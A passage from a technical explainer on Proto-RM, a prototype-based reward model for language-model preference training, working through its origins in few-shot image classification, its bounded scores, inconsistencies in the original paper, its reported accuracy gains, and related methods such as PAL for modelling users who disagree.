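Proto-RM, the reward model of Zhang and colleagues, replaces the embedding of a response with a combination of prototypes and scores that combination. Its parts come from two older methods for classifying images from a few examples. Most of what is unclear about Proto-RM is how those parts fit a reward model, so this section first describes them in their original setting.

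### Prototypical networks

Retraining a network on five photographs of an unfamiliar bird would mostly teach it those five photographs. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, therefore leave the network alone when a new category arrives and use it only to turn images into embeddings. The prototype of category k, whose labelled examples form the set S_k, is the average described earlier:

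$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{x_i \in S_k} h(x_i)$$

To classify a new image x, the system measures the squared distance d from its embedding to every prototype. A softmax then turns the distances into probabilities that add up to 1, with closer prototypes getting more:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d(h(x),\, c_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(h(x),\, c_j)}}$$

With two categories at squared distances 1 and 2, the closer one gets a probability of 0.73 and the other 0.27.

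The network has to learn embeddings whose averages make good prototypes, so it trains on the same kind of task it will be used for. Each training step draws some categories at random, builds prototypes from a few examples of each, classifies other examples of the same categories, and adjusts the network to make the right answers more probable. Snell and colleagues tested the trained network on mini-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, where it had to tell apart five categories it had not seen in training. With one example per category, it was right 49.4% of the time, compared with 43.6% for the best earlier method they list. With five examples per category, it was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 60.6%.

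Squared distance worked much better than cosine similarity in these tests. Snell and colleagues suggest this is likely because the average of a set of points is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them, and cosine similarity has no matching property.

They also show that the classifier is simpler than it looks. The exponent in the softmax expands to

$$-\lVert h - c_k \rVert^2 = -\,h \cdot h + 2\,c_k \cdot h - c_k \cdot c_k$$

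The term h · h is the same for every category, so it cancels, leaving a linear function of the embedding with weights 2c_k and a constant term. The cancellation and linearity also hold for Proto-RM and determine much of its behavior.

### Several prototypes for one category

An average describes a category poorly if its members differ a lot. *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning* (Allen, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with alphabets. Images of one handwritten letter look alike, but the average of a whole alphabet may not be close to any of its letters. Giving each new item the category of its single nearest example copes with varied categories but can be misled by unusual examples. In the paper's tests on mini-ImageNet with five examples per category, this method reached 59.4% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for one average per category.

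Their method, infinite mixture prototypes, lets the data decide how many prototypes a category gets:

1. Start with one prototype per category, the average of its labelled examples.
2. Go through the labelled examples. If the squared distance from an example to the nearest prototype of its own category exceeds a threshold λ, make that example a new prototype of the category.
3. Divide each example among its category's prototypes, with closer prototypes getting a larger share, and recompute each prototype as the weighted average of its shares.
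4. Compare a new image with the nearest prototype of every category, using the softmax above.

Suppose that embeddings are single numbers, that category A has examples at 0, 0.2 and 5, and that λ is 4. A's average is 1.73. The examples at 0 and 0.2 have squared distances from it of 3.0 and 2.4, which are below λ. The example at 5 has a squared distance of 10.7, so it becomes a second prototype. Step 3 then moves the first prototype to about 0.1 if the variance is 1. If category B has its prototype at 3.5, a new image at 4.6 goes to A with a probability of 74%, because A's second prototype is 0.4 away and B's prototype is 1.1 away. With a single average per category, the image would have gone to B.

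Step 2 uses the examples' labels, which the system already has. Step 4 doesn't need the new image's label, which the system is trying to predict.

Infinite mixture prototypes raised accuracy on the alphabet task from 65.2% with single averages to 92.0%. On mini-ImageNet, where categories are more uniform in the embedding, accuracy rose only from 66.1% to 68.1%. In the published version, Allen and colleagues put the gain on varied categories at 10 to 25 percentage points. In an experiment more relevant to unfamiliar data, they trained on 40% of the characters in each alphabet and tested on the remaining characters of the same alphabets. Accuracy with single averages fell from 92.4% on the familiar characters to 77.7% on the others, while accuracy with infinite mixture prototypes fell only from 99.0% to 94.9%. This is a fairly mild distribution shift, and the categories were fixed and clear-cut,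 which preferences are not.

### The threshold, and a missing minus sign

The rule for creating prototypes comes from Kulis and Jordan (2011), in *Revisiting k-means*, who used it to group unlabelled data. They proved that repeating it, with each example assigned wholly to its nearest cluster, never increases the quantity

$$\sum_{i} \lVert x_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of clusters})$$

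where μ is the centre of the cluster to which an example belongs. So λ is the price of a cluster. An example at squared distance 8 from the nearest centre deserves a cluster of its own if λ is 5, but not if λ is 10. The outcome depends on the order in which the examples arrive, as Kulis and Jordan point out.

They derive the rule from a statistical model in which σ is the variance of examples around their centre, ρ is the variance of the centres, and d here is the number of numbers in an embedding. A setting called α controls how readily the model starts new clusters. These are linked by

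$$\alpha = \left(1 + \frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right)^{d/2} e^{-\lambda / 2\sigma} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = 2\sigma \ln\!\left(\frac{(1+\rho/\sigma)^{d/2}}{\alpha}\right)$$

Allen and colleagues print the fraction upside down, as do Zhang and colleagues, which reverses the sign of the threshold λ. With σ and ρ both at 5, α at 0.1 and embeddings of 64 numbers, λ should be about 245, but the printed formula gives about −245. Squared distances are never negative, so they would always exceed that threshold, and every example would become a prototype.

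This is probably only a misprint in the image experiments, because a method that stored every example should behave much like nearest neighbours, but infinite mixture prototypes beat nearest neighbours by almost 9 points on mini-ImageNet. There is no comparable check for Proto-RM.

In the correct formula, α contributes only 23 of the 245. With the same variances and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, λ would be about 14,200, and α would still contribute 23. So in a large language model, the two variances and the embedding size almost entirely determine when a new prototype appears.

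### Proto-RM, step by step

Zhang and colleagues apply these ideas to preference pairs by treating "chosen" and "rejected" as the two categories. Their reward model starts from GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights.

The network produces one embedding for the prompt and one for the response. Their lengths vary, so Proto-RM pads each prompt embedding with zeros to match the longest one, does the same for the responses, and joins the two. The varying lengths presumably mean that the embeddings hold separate numbers for every token, although Zhang and colleagues don't state this.

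If Proto-RM pads shorter responses with zeros, a response's length can influence its distances to the prototypes. When Proto-RM compares a short response with a prototype made from long ones, each of the prototype's numbers that lines up with a padded zero adds its square to the distance. A response could then be far from a prototype simply because it is shorter. This is a drawback for a method meant to generalize better, since ordinary reward models already learn to favour length.

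Proto-RM makes its first prototypes by picking labelled examples at random and averaging their embeddings in groups of two, keeping chosen and rejected responses apart. The network's weights stay frozen during this step. In the three-number example with the student's email, suppose two chosen responses have the embeddings (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.5). Their average, (0.7, 0.2, 0.4), becomes a chosen prototype. Two rejected responses with embeddings (0.1, 0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.2) give the rejected prototype (0.2, 0.5, 0.3).

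Averaging makes sense for letters because images of the same letter share a shape. Two chosen responses might be a polite email and a pasta recipe, and it's not obvious what their average would represent. Chosen responses vary much more than images of one letter, which is a good reason to use many prototypes instead of one.

During training, Proto-RM adds a response as a new prototype if it lies further than λ from the existing ones, up to a cap on the number of additions. The printed sign of λ matters because with a negative threshold every response would qualify, and Proto-RM would add the first ones it processed until it reached the cap.

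**Weights.** Proto-RM converts the squared distances from the response to the prototypes into weights, using the same softmax as a prototypical network:

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-d(h,\,p_k)}}{\sum_j e^{-d(h,\,p_j)}}$$

Here h is the embedding of the prompt and response together, and p_k is a prototype. The squared distance between h and p_k is the sum of a prompt part and a response part. The prompt part is the same for both responses to a prompt, so prototypes built from similar prompts get more weight for both, and only the response part can distinguish them.

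**Dropping similar prototypes.** Before computing the weights, Proto-RM drops a share of the prototypes, those with the highest cosine similarity to others in their category. Near-copies would otherwise count several times. For example, if one prototype scores +1 at squared distance 1 and another scores −1 at squared distance 2, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the blended score is 0.46. If the first prototype has an exact copy, the two copies together get 0.84 of the weight, and the score rises to 0.69 for the same response. Unlike squared distance, cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so the procedure can also drop prototypes that point the same way but lie far apart.

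**Replacing the embedding.** The new embedding is the weighted average of the prototypes, and the linear layer u scores it:

$$h' = \sum_k w_k \, p_k, \qquad r = u \cdot h'$$

Suppose both prototypes from the email illustration enter the average. The polite reply, at (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), has squared distances of 0.02 to the chosen prototype and 0.33 to the rejected one, which give weights of 0.58 and 0.42. Its new embedding is about (0.49, 0.33, 0.36). With u = (2, −1, 0.5) as before, it scores 0.83. The curt reply has weights of 0.42 and 0.58 and scores 0.61. Without the prototypes, the same linear layer scored the replies 1.3 and 0.1. The polite reply still scores higher, but the Bradley-Terry probability of a person preferring it falls from 77% to 55%, because averaging the prototypes brings the two replies' embeddings closer together.

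**Losses.** Training mainly minimises the standard Bradley-Terry loss on the two scores, and its adjustments reach the prototypes as well as the network. A second term, the diversity loss, controls how spread out the prototypes are:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \ln\big(\,|D - \tau| + 1\,\big)$$

D is the average distance between prototypes, and τ is a target that the developer sets. The total loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a multiple of this term. If τ is 3, the term equals ln 3, or about 1.10, for average distances of both 1 and 5, so it can pull prototypes together as well as push them apart. Two prototypes can still coincide if the others are far enough apart to keep the average on target. After training, Proto-RM shifts all scores by a constant so that a reference set averages 0, which doesn't change any rankings.

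### The score cannot leave the prototypes' range

The linear layer can score a prototype just as it scores a response. Write s_k = u · p_k for the score of prototype k. Because the layer is linear, it makes no difference whether the model blends the prototypes first and scores the blend, or scores the prototypes first and blends the scores:

$$r = u \cdot \sum_k w_k \, p_k = \sum_k w_k \,(u \cdot p_k) = \sum_k w_k \, s_k$$

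The weights are positive and add up to 1. The score of any response is therefore a weighted average of the prototypes' own scores, and it lies between the lowest and the highest of them:

$$\min_k s_k \;\le\; r \;\le\; \max_k s_k$$

The same holds if the linear layer adds a constant. In the email example, the chosen prototype scores 1.4 and the rejected one 0.05, so no reply could score 2.

An ordinary scoring layer has no such limit. With the same u, an odd response with embedding (10, −10, 0) would score 30, and a policy in training would have a strong incentive to produce more like it. A bounded score limits this incentive. Under the training objective described earlier, if all prototype scores lie between −1 and 1 and β is 0.5, training can change the ratio between two responses' probabilities by a factor of at most e^(2/β) = e⁴, or about 55. This bound might protect a policy against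 the most extreme reward errors, but the policy can still learn to produce many bad responses that lie close to the best prototype.

The limit restricts how strongly the reward model can favor one response over another. With prototype scores of +1 and −1, the scores of two responses can differ by at most 2, so the model can never assign a preference more than 88% probability, however obvious it is. Training can raise this maximum by pushing the prototypes' scores further apart. The range is therefore fixed only once training stops, and neither of the two losses directly keeps it narrow.

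Prototype-based reward models also have trouble scoring responses that are better than every prototype. A reply that combines the courtesy of one prototype with the clarity of another gets a score between theirs, even though a person might well prefer it to both.

### Responses far from every prototype

The softmax depends only on the differences between squared distances. In the example with prototypes scoring +1 and −1, a response at squared distances 1 and 2 scores 0.46. A response at squared distances 100 and 101 gets the same weights and therefore the same score, although it resembles neither prototype. The score alone doesn't show whether a response is close to any prototype.

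The model can even become more confident as a response gets farther from both prototypes. Suppose embeddings are single numbers, with the +1 prototype at 1 and the −1 prototype at −1. A response at 0.25 has squared distances of 0.5625 and 1.5625, and it scores 0.46. An unfamiliar response at 5, far from both prototypes, has squared distances of 16 and 36. The difference of 20 gives it a score of almost exactly 1, which is the maximum.

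This follows from the cancellation that Snell and colleagues worked out. It did little harm in their tests, where the new image always came from one of the listed categories. A reward model often has to score unfamiliar responses, and it would be useful to know when nothing similar is stored. Proto-RM already calculates the distances needed to check this, since it compares them with λ when deciding whether to create a prototype. A developer could run the same comparison on new responses and distrust the scores of those beyond the threshold, though Zhang and colleagues don't propose this.

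The opposite problem arises when the gaps between distances are large. Two embeddings of 4,096 numbers that differ by just 0.1 in every position have a squared distance of about 41, so it would be unsurprising for a reply's distances to two prototypes to differ by 10 or more. With a gap of 10, the nearest prototype gets 99.995% of the weight, so the score is practically that prototype's score, and two replies with the same nearest prototype nearly tie. Allen and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing distances by a learned variance when they share examples among prototypes. Proto-RM also learns a variance, but uses it only in the formula for λ, not in the weights. The network could still reduce the problem by learning to produce embeddings that lie closer together.

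### What prototypes can do that a linear layer cannot

If there is just one chosen and one rejected prototype, the replacement changes the size of scores but can't improve on what a linear layer could do. Write p₊ and p₋ for the two prototypes and d₊ and d₋ for the squared distances to them. The weight of the chosen prototype is

$$w_+ = \sigma(d_- - d_+), \qquad d_- - d_+ = 2\,h \cdot (p_+ - p_-) + \lVert p_- \rVert^2 - \lVert p_+ \rVert^2$$

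where σ is now the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The score rises with w₊ whenever the chosen prototype scores higher than the rejected one, and w₊ rises with h · (p₊ − p₋). So the model ranks responses exactly as a linear layer with the weights p₊ − p₋ would. In the email illustration those weights are (0.5, −0.3, 0.1).

With three prototypes, a reward model can produce rankings that a linear layer can't. Suppose a single number measures how formal a reply is, and people dislike both extremes. If prototypes at 0, 1 and 2 have scores of −1, +1 and −1, a moderately formal reply at 1 scores 0.15, and replies at 0 and 2 score −0.47. A linear layer's score can only rise or only fall as formality increases, so it can't rank the middle reply first.

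For varied categories, this kind of flexibility made a large difference in the experiments of Allen and colleagues. On the alphabet task, multiple prototypes got 92.0%, while MAML, a method whose decisions are linear in the embedding, got 61.9%. But those networks had only four small layers. Snell and colleagues suspect that their linear classifier works well because the network can learn whatever non-linearity the task needs. A language model with billions of weights could learn embeddings in which "moderately formal" has its own direction, and a linear layer would then be enough. We can't tell from the algebra whether Proto-RM gains anything from its extra prototypes. Zhang and colleagues report small accuracy gains, at most 2.3 percentage points.

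### What the Proto-RM paper leaves open

The biggest gap concerns which prototypes enter the average. The pseudocode sets a response's distance to every prototype of the other category to infinity, which gives those prototypes no weight. Each response is thus a blend of prototypes from its own category, chosen or rejected. This is possible in training, when the labels are available, but for a new response the label is what the reward model has to predict.

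The rule seems to be borrowed from infinite mixture prototypes, where it applies only to the labelled examples used to build the prototypes. That method compares new images with the prototypes of every category. Proto-RM's pseudocode has no separate step for new cases.

The rule would also cause trouble in training, because the labels would determine the scores. Suppose every chosen prototype scores 3 and every rejected prototype −3. Each chosen response would then score 3 and each rejected response −3, whatever they contain. The Bradley-Terry loss would drop to 0.002, and the network could reach this low loss without learning anything about the responses. If the evaluation had used labels the same way, accuracy would have been close to 100%. Zhang and colleagues report 59% to 69% for Proto-RM on two of their three datasets, so their tests evidently didn't use labels this way.

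Other passages in the paper describe the step in other ways:

| Part of the paper | Prototypes that take part | Works for a new response? |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode and the first formula for the average | All those in the response's own category | No |
| Opening description of the prototypes | Nearby ones from both categories, whose proportions decide the label | Yes |
| Softmax formula | Those that remain after dropping similar ones, although the text mentions only the response's own category | Only if both categories count |
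| Appendix on running time | The closest few out of all prototypes | Yes |

The simplest interpretation that works for a new response is that the model pools the prototypes of both categories. The score then stays within the bounded range. This is also true if the model uses only the closest few prototypes, since their weights also add up to 1.

Of the two formulas for the average, only the first divides the weighted sum by the number of prototypes. With two prototypes, the division turns the score of 0.46 into 0.23. With 100 prototypes scoring between −1 and +1, all scores would fall between −0.01 and +0.01. The division doesn't change the ranking of responses scored against the same number of prototypes. But scores would shrink whenever training added a prototype, and smaller scores weaken the reward's effect on a policy, as a larger β does. The weights already add up to 1, so the second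 formula is probably the intended one.

The second formula is also inconsistent, because it sums over all the prototypes while the softmax for its weights normalizes over only those that remain after some are dropped. As written, the weights could add up to more than 1, and scores could fall outside the prototypes' range. Zhang and colleagues presumably meant both sums to cover only the remaining prototypes.

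Several symbols also have two meanings. In the formula for λ, ρ is the spread of the prototypes, and it starts at 5. In the softmax, ρ is the dropout ratio, and the sum includes ρ times the total number of prototypes, rounded down. A ratio of 5 would require five times as many prototypes as exist, so these must be two different quantities, and the paper gives no value for the second. The 5 may not belong to ρ at all, because Zhang and colleagues take their default settings from Allen and colleagues, who start σ at 5 on one of their datasets and re-estimate ρ from the prototypes in each training step. Likewise, α is both the readiness to create clusters, set at 0.1, and the number multiplied by the initial prototype count to cap how many prototypes can be added. At 0.1, the cap would allow 10 additions to 100 prototypes, yet the paper also describes runs in which the number doubled and tripled.

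Code would answer most of these questions. Allen and colleagues released theirs for infinite mixture prototypes, but Zhang and colleagues' 2024 paper doesn't link to any, and its page in the ACL Anthology, the conference's archive, has only a PDF. Anyone who rebuilds Proto-RM has to choose a rule for scoring new responses, the share of prototypes to drop and the sign of the threshold. If the rebuilt version did better or worse than the published one, it would be hard to tell whether the idea or one of these choices was responsible.

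## Did prototypes make the reward model more accurate?

Proto-RM, which Zhang and colleagues presented in August 2024, was slightly more accurate than a plain reward model in what seem to be the only published tests of prototypes in reward models. It ranked more preference pairs correctly in all nine comparisons, by 0.39 to 2.31 percentage points. It's less clear how much of this gain came from the prototypes, and the claim that Proto-RM needs only a fifth of the labels is weaker than it sounds.

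### The nine comparisons

Both reward models started from GPT-J, a 2021 model. Zhang and colleagues trained them on 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels in three datasets, for up to five passes through the data. WebGPT has pairs of answers to questions, and Summarize has pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The third dataset is Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, or Pairwise for short. The table also includes the plain model's accuracy when trained on all the labels.

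| Dataset | Labelled pairs | Plain model (%) | Proto-RM (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 979 (5%) | 57.46 | 58.94 | 1.48 |
| | 1,958 (10%) | 58.86 | 59.30 | 0.44 |
| | 3,916 (20%) | 58.41 | 60.56 | 2.15 |
| | 19,578 (100%) | 60.17 | not reported | |
| Pairwise | 1,657 (5%) | 98.96 | 99.44 | 0.48 |
| | 3,314 (10%) | 99.14 | 99.65 | 0.51 |
| | 6,629 (20%) | 99.45 | 99.84 | 0.39 |
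| | 33,143 (100%) | 99.89 | not reported | |
| Summarize | 9,692 (5%) | 65.36 | 67.67 | 2.31 |
| | 19,384 (10%) | 66.51 | 67.76 | 1.25 |
| | 38,768 (20%) | 67.46 | 68.72 | 1.26 |
| | 193,841 (100%) | 68.88 | not reported | |

If prototypes make better use of scarce labels, they should help most when labels are scarcest. That happened on Summarize, but on WebGPT the largest gain came with the most labels. The experiments also don't cover training sets of a few hundred pairs, where prototypes would be most useful.

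Zhang and colleagues misdescribe parts of their own table. They report WebGPT gains of 1.48 to 2.15 points, which leaves out a gain of 0.44, and Pairwise gains of 0.48 to 0.59, when the range is 0.39 to 0.51. They also call the 1.26-point gain on Summarize the largest, although the gain with 5% of the labels was 2.31. Since that last error understates the method's benefit, these mistakes are probably left over from an earlier draft. The limitations section also has a paragraph on how often language researchers cite older work, which seems to belong to a different paper.

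Each accuracy has a margin of 0.11 to 0.29 points, which Zhang and colleagues don't explain. The margin probably describes variation between repeated runs on the same test pairs. It can't be the sampling error from testing on a limited number of pairs, because a standard error of 0.21 points at 57.46% accuracy would require about 55,000 test pairs, and the whole WebGPT dataset has 19,578. The paper doesn't give the size of the test sets, but with 2,000 pairs, the standard error of each WebGPT accuracy would be about 1.1 points. The plain model's accuracy on WebGPT also fell by 0.45 points when its labels doubled from 1,958 to 3,916, a change as large as the smallest gain from prototypes on that dataset.

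Proto-RM's wins in all nine comparisons are still some evidence that it is more accurate. If the two models were equally accurate and the comparisons independent, Proto-RM would win all nine by chance one time in 512. But the three comparisons on each dataset presumably share their test pairs, so a test set that happened to favor Proto-RM would affect all three. If each dataset counts as one comparison, the chance of winning them all is one in eight.

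Uneven tuning could also produce gains of this size. It changed scores by much more in Malik and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate but don't say whether they searched separately for the plain model.

### Does 20% of the labels match the full set?

Zhang and colleagues claim that Proto-RM trained on 20% of the labels is as effective as a plain reward model trained on all of them. Their results support this, with Proto-RM scoring 60.56% against the plain model's 60.17% on WebGPT, 99.84% against 99.89% on Pairwise, and 68.72% against 68.88% on Summarize.

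However, the plain model also needed few of the labels. On Summarize, the last 155,000 labels raised its accuracy only from 67.46% to 68.88%. On Pairwise, it already reached 98.96% with 1,657 labels, so prototypes could save almost no labels there. The dataset's name suggests that its pairs are synthetic, which might explain why they are so easy to tell apart.

It is fairer to compare the gain from prototypes with the gain from extra labels. On Summarize, the prototypes recovered 1.26 of the 1.42 points that the plain model gained by going from 20% to 100% of the labels. On WebGPT, they recovered more than all of the 1.76 points. Proto-RM with 9,692 Summarize labels also did slightly better than the plain model with 38,768 (67.67% against 67.46%). At the $0.10 to $0.70 per label mentioned earlier, the additional 29,000 or so labels would cost between $2,900 and $20,400. This saving is probably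 the paper's best argument for the method, although it rests on one dataset.

Changing the base model may improve a reward model's accuracy more than adding prototypes. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports gains of 3% to 14% from replacing the popular Llama 3 models with the best model of similar size. For small sets of labels, *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) proposes creating artificial preference pairs directly as embeddings, which avoids writing and labelling new responses. Zhang and colleagues compared Proto-RM only with the plain model. They also report no accuracy for Proto-RM with all the labels, so it's unclear whether prototypes improve accuracy when labels are plentiful.

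### Which parts of the method helped

Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that change or remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. They plot the results of both over the course of training.

The first compared two ways of getting more prototypes. Some reward models had two or three times the default number from the beginning, while others started with the default number and added prototypes during training until they reached the same number. The second group was more accurate, and its accuracy fluctuated less. Adding a prototype only when a response is far from the existing ones therefore seems to work better than starting with a larger random set.

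The second ablation tested dropping some of the prototypes before the model computes its weights. This improved accuracy, and dropping the most similar prototypes worked slightly better than dropping them at random. Since random dropping gave most of the benefit, removing near-copies is probably not the main reason the step helps. It may stop the model from relying too heavily on any one prototype, as dropout does for units in ordinary neural networks.

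Neither ablation tests whether having many prototypes helps. The obvious control would use one chosen and one rejected prototype, which would rank responses as a linear layer does. If this control did as well as the full method, the gains would have to come from something else, such as blending prototypes limiting how closely the model can fit its training pairs. Zhang and colleagues also don't report results without the diversity loss.

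### The policies trained with Proto-RM

Zhang and colleagues then trained GPT-J as a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4 grade the results out of 10 for accuracy, relevance, completeness and expression. Five people also graded the policies on Summarize, and the table shows the average of their grades.

| | People, plain | People, Proto-RM | GPT-4, plain | GPT-4, Proto-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
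| Accuracy | 6.73 | 7.13 | 6.73 | 7.07 |
| Relevance | 7.11 | 7.25 | 7.30 | 7.40 |
| Completeness | 6.80 | 7.07 | 6.50 | 6.93 |
| Expression | 7.30 | 7.47 | 7.24 | 7.57 |
| Overall | 6.98 | 7.23 | 6.94 | 7.24 |

All five human graders gave the Proto-RM policy a higher overall grade, by 0.14 to 0.36 points. GPT-4's grades differ by 0.30 points, although Zhang and colleagues describe the overall gain as 0.4 to 0.54 points in the main text. They don't say how many summaries the people graded, or whether the graders knew which policy wrote each one. If the graders knew, their expectations could easily account for a difference of a quarter of a point.

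Zhang and colleagues also don't report how strongly the training pushed the policies towards high scores. Testing whether Proto-RM's bounded scores limit over-optimisation would require much longer training or a weaker drift penalty, and they report no such experiment.

Zhang and colleagues' toxicity results are hard to interpret. They trained a plain reward model and Proto-RM for a single pass on increasing shares of a toxicity dataset. The plain model scored 0.574, 0.610 and 0.633, and Proto-RM scored 0.588, 0.625 and 0.654. The caption calls these numbers "toxicity levels", but they make more sense as accuracies. If they measured toxicity, Proto-RM would be the more toxic of the two and both would get worse with more data, yet Zhang and colleagues count the result as a success. If they are accuracies, Proto-RM's gains are 1.4 to 2.1 points, similar to those on WebGPT. The paper also gives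 the largest share of the data as 15% in the table and 20% in the text.

Proto-RM took 28% longer than the plain model to train and test on 8,552 samples (1 hour 58 minutes against 1 hour 32 minutes). That seems a modest amount of extra time to spend if the gains are real.

### Other datasets and newer base models

Zhang and colleagues tested each reward model only on new examples from the dataset it had trained on, so the results don't show whether prototypes help under a distribution shift. They could have tested this by training on Summarize and testing on WebGPT. The squared distances give some reason to doubt that prototypes would help, because a response far from every prototype can still get an extreme score.

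It is also unclear whether the gains would carry over to current language models. Prototypes work best if chosen and rejected responses tend to lie in different parts of the embedding space. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) looked for this separation in three newer model families, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The average embeddings of chosen and rejected responses were distinct, and shuffling the labels made them coincide. But the two groups mostly overlapped, so one average per label describes them poorly.

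Both the prompt and the starting model matter for anyone rebuilding Proto-RM on a newer model. When Galatolo and Beloucif averaged over the prompt as well as the response, they could no longer tell the groups apart. Proto-RM's distances also include the prompt, so differences between prompts could hide differences in quality. On PRISM, a dataset of ratings from many countries, the separation was clear in a base model but shrank or vanished in the version trained to be an assistant.

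The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the embeddings from 500 labelled pairs, leaving the language model unchanged. It was right 57–62% of the time on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers. HH-RLHF comes from the same work as Zhang and colleagues' toxicity data, which is a further reason to read their toxicity figures as accuracies. With Qwen 3 0.6B and the same 500 labels, a fine-tuned classifier beat the linear one by 10 points on the Nectar dataset (85.5% against 75.3%) but lost by 5 on UltraFeedback (57.2% against 62.1%). The gap between the two methods shifted by about 15 points from one dataset to the other, far more than Proto-RM's gains, so a lead of a point or two on three datasets may not hold on a fourth.

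Small gains can still be worth having when the labels are noisy. Galatolo and Beloucif note that two annotators agree on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs, and they treat this as roughly the highest accuracy a model can reach. The real limit may be higher. If every annotator picks the better response with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 63% when p is about 0.755, so a perfect model would match about 75.5% of the labels. If annotators instead choose at random on most pairs and always agree on the rest, the limit is 63%. For a reward model at 60% accuracy, a two-point gain could be most of the possible improvement or a small part of it.

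### Prototype methods since 2024

As of October 2026, no other team appears to have published a replication of Proto-RM or a direct successor that scores responses by blending prototypes learned from everyone's pooled preferences. The most similar methods use parts of the idea.

Gong, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Preference Coding*, learn a set of embeddings called codes, each meant to stand for one factor behind people's preferences. They steer the policy directly and train no separate reward model. If z is a code, the probability that a person prefers y⁺ becomes an average over the codes:

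$$P(y^{+} \succ y^{-} \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, P(y^{+} \succ y^{-} \mid x, z)$$

The weights p(z | x) depend on the prompt. Gong and colleagues give the example of a question about how to kill a Python process, which calls for much less caution than one about killing a person. Suppose there are two codes, for helpfulness and safety, and direct instructions are preferred with a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. If helpfulness gets 90% of the weight for the Python question, direct instructions are preferred 82% of the time. If safety gets 90% of the weight for the other question, they are preferred 18% of the time.

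Gong and colleagues' training procedure avoids the problem with labels in Proto-RM's pseudocode. One network takes both responses and the label and infers which codes explain the choice. A second network takes only the prompt and is trained to predict the weights the first network gives the codes. After training, the method uses only the second network, so it doesn't need a label for a new case. Gong and colleagues report that the codes improved three preference-training algorithms on each of three base models. This test is broader than Proto-RM's, but it measured policies, so it doesn't show whether the codes would make a reward model's scores more accurate.

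The method in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) is closer to the original prototypical networks, because it averages labelled examples and trains no weights. It runs up to 130 solved examples through a language model and averages the outputs of the attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. A search then selects the most useful heads. To score a new response, the method asks the model whether the response meets the criterion, inserts the stored averages at the selected heads, and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score.

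With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base, the prototype-based reward model ranked 77.2% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 74.6% for the same base model acting as a judge with eight in-context examples. On the benchmark's harder chat questions, it scored 57.1% and the judge scored 61.4%. These comparisons are with other methods that need only a few examples, so they don't show whether a reward model trained on the same 130 labels would have done better.

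*Silence the Judge* (2026) uses no labels. It rewards a rollout according to how close its embedding is to a central point. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the embeddings of 913 correct answers were an average distance of 0.249 from the centre, while those of 34 wrong answers were 1.029 away. But about 96% of these answers were correct, so the centre was almost certain to represent correct answers. On a problem that the policy usually gets wrong, the centre would probably represent a common mistake, and training would reinforce it.

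## Can prototypes represent people who disagree?

Proto-RM's prototypes represent groups of responses, and it gives a response the same score for every user. PAL, a method by Chen and colleagues, uses prototypes to represent people's tastes, so the same response can score well for one user and badly for another.

### Why a single score averages disagreement away

Suppose 100 people compare a formal email with a casual one. Sixty always prefer the formal email and forty always prefer the casual one. A Bradley-Terry model fits these votes best by scoring the formal email ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 higher, which gives it a 60% chance of winning. This matches the overall vote, but no individual voter prefers the formal email 60% of the time. The model ranks the formal email first for everyone, so it is always wrong about the forty people who prefer the casual one, and more labels from the same people won't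 change this.

With an even split, the two emails would get the same score and the model would satisfy neither group, as Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. Taking a majority vote before training, which *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes as common, makes the problem worse because it removes the minority's choices from the training data.

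Training a separate reward model for each person would need far too many labels. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) sorts people into clusters and trains one model per cluster. PAL also learns shared tastes, but it represents each person as a mixture of several.

### How PAL scores a response

PAL builds on the ideal point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs introduced in 1950. Each person has an ideal point in some space and prefers whichever option lies closer to it. Chen and colleagues learn this space from data. A small network f, shared by everyone, maps embeddings into the space and so determines which responses count as similar. Everyone also shares K prototypes, p₁ to p_K. Only the weights differ by person, and person i has K nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

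In the variant called PAL-A, the weights blend the prototypes into the person's ideal point a_i, and the score falls with the squared distance from it:

$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad r_i(x,y) = -\lVert f(h(x,y)) - f(a_i) \rVert^2$$

Chen and colleagues print the distance without the minus sign and call it a reward, so in their notation a lower reward is better.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, one for formality and one for detail, and f leaves them unchanged. One prototype is at (1, 0), formal and brief, and the other is at (0, 1), casual and detailed. Anna's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which puts her ideal point at (0.9, 0.1). Ben's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so his ideal point is at (0.2, 0.8).

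| | Anna's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Formal, brief reply at (0.8, 0.2) | −0.02 | −0.72 |
| Casual, detailed reply at (0.1, 0.7) | −1.00 | −0.02 |
| Chance of preferring the formal reply | 73% | 33% |

The variant called PAL-B lets the ideal depend on the prompt, because somebody may want brief answers to factual questions and long ones to requests for advice. Each prototype is now a function g_k that turns a prompt into an ideal direction, and the score is the dot product of the response with the person's blend of those directions:

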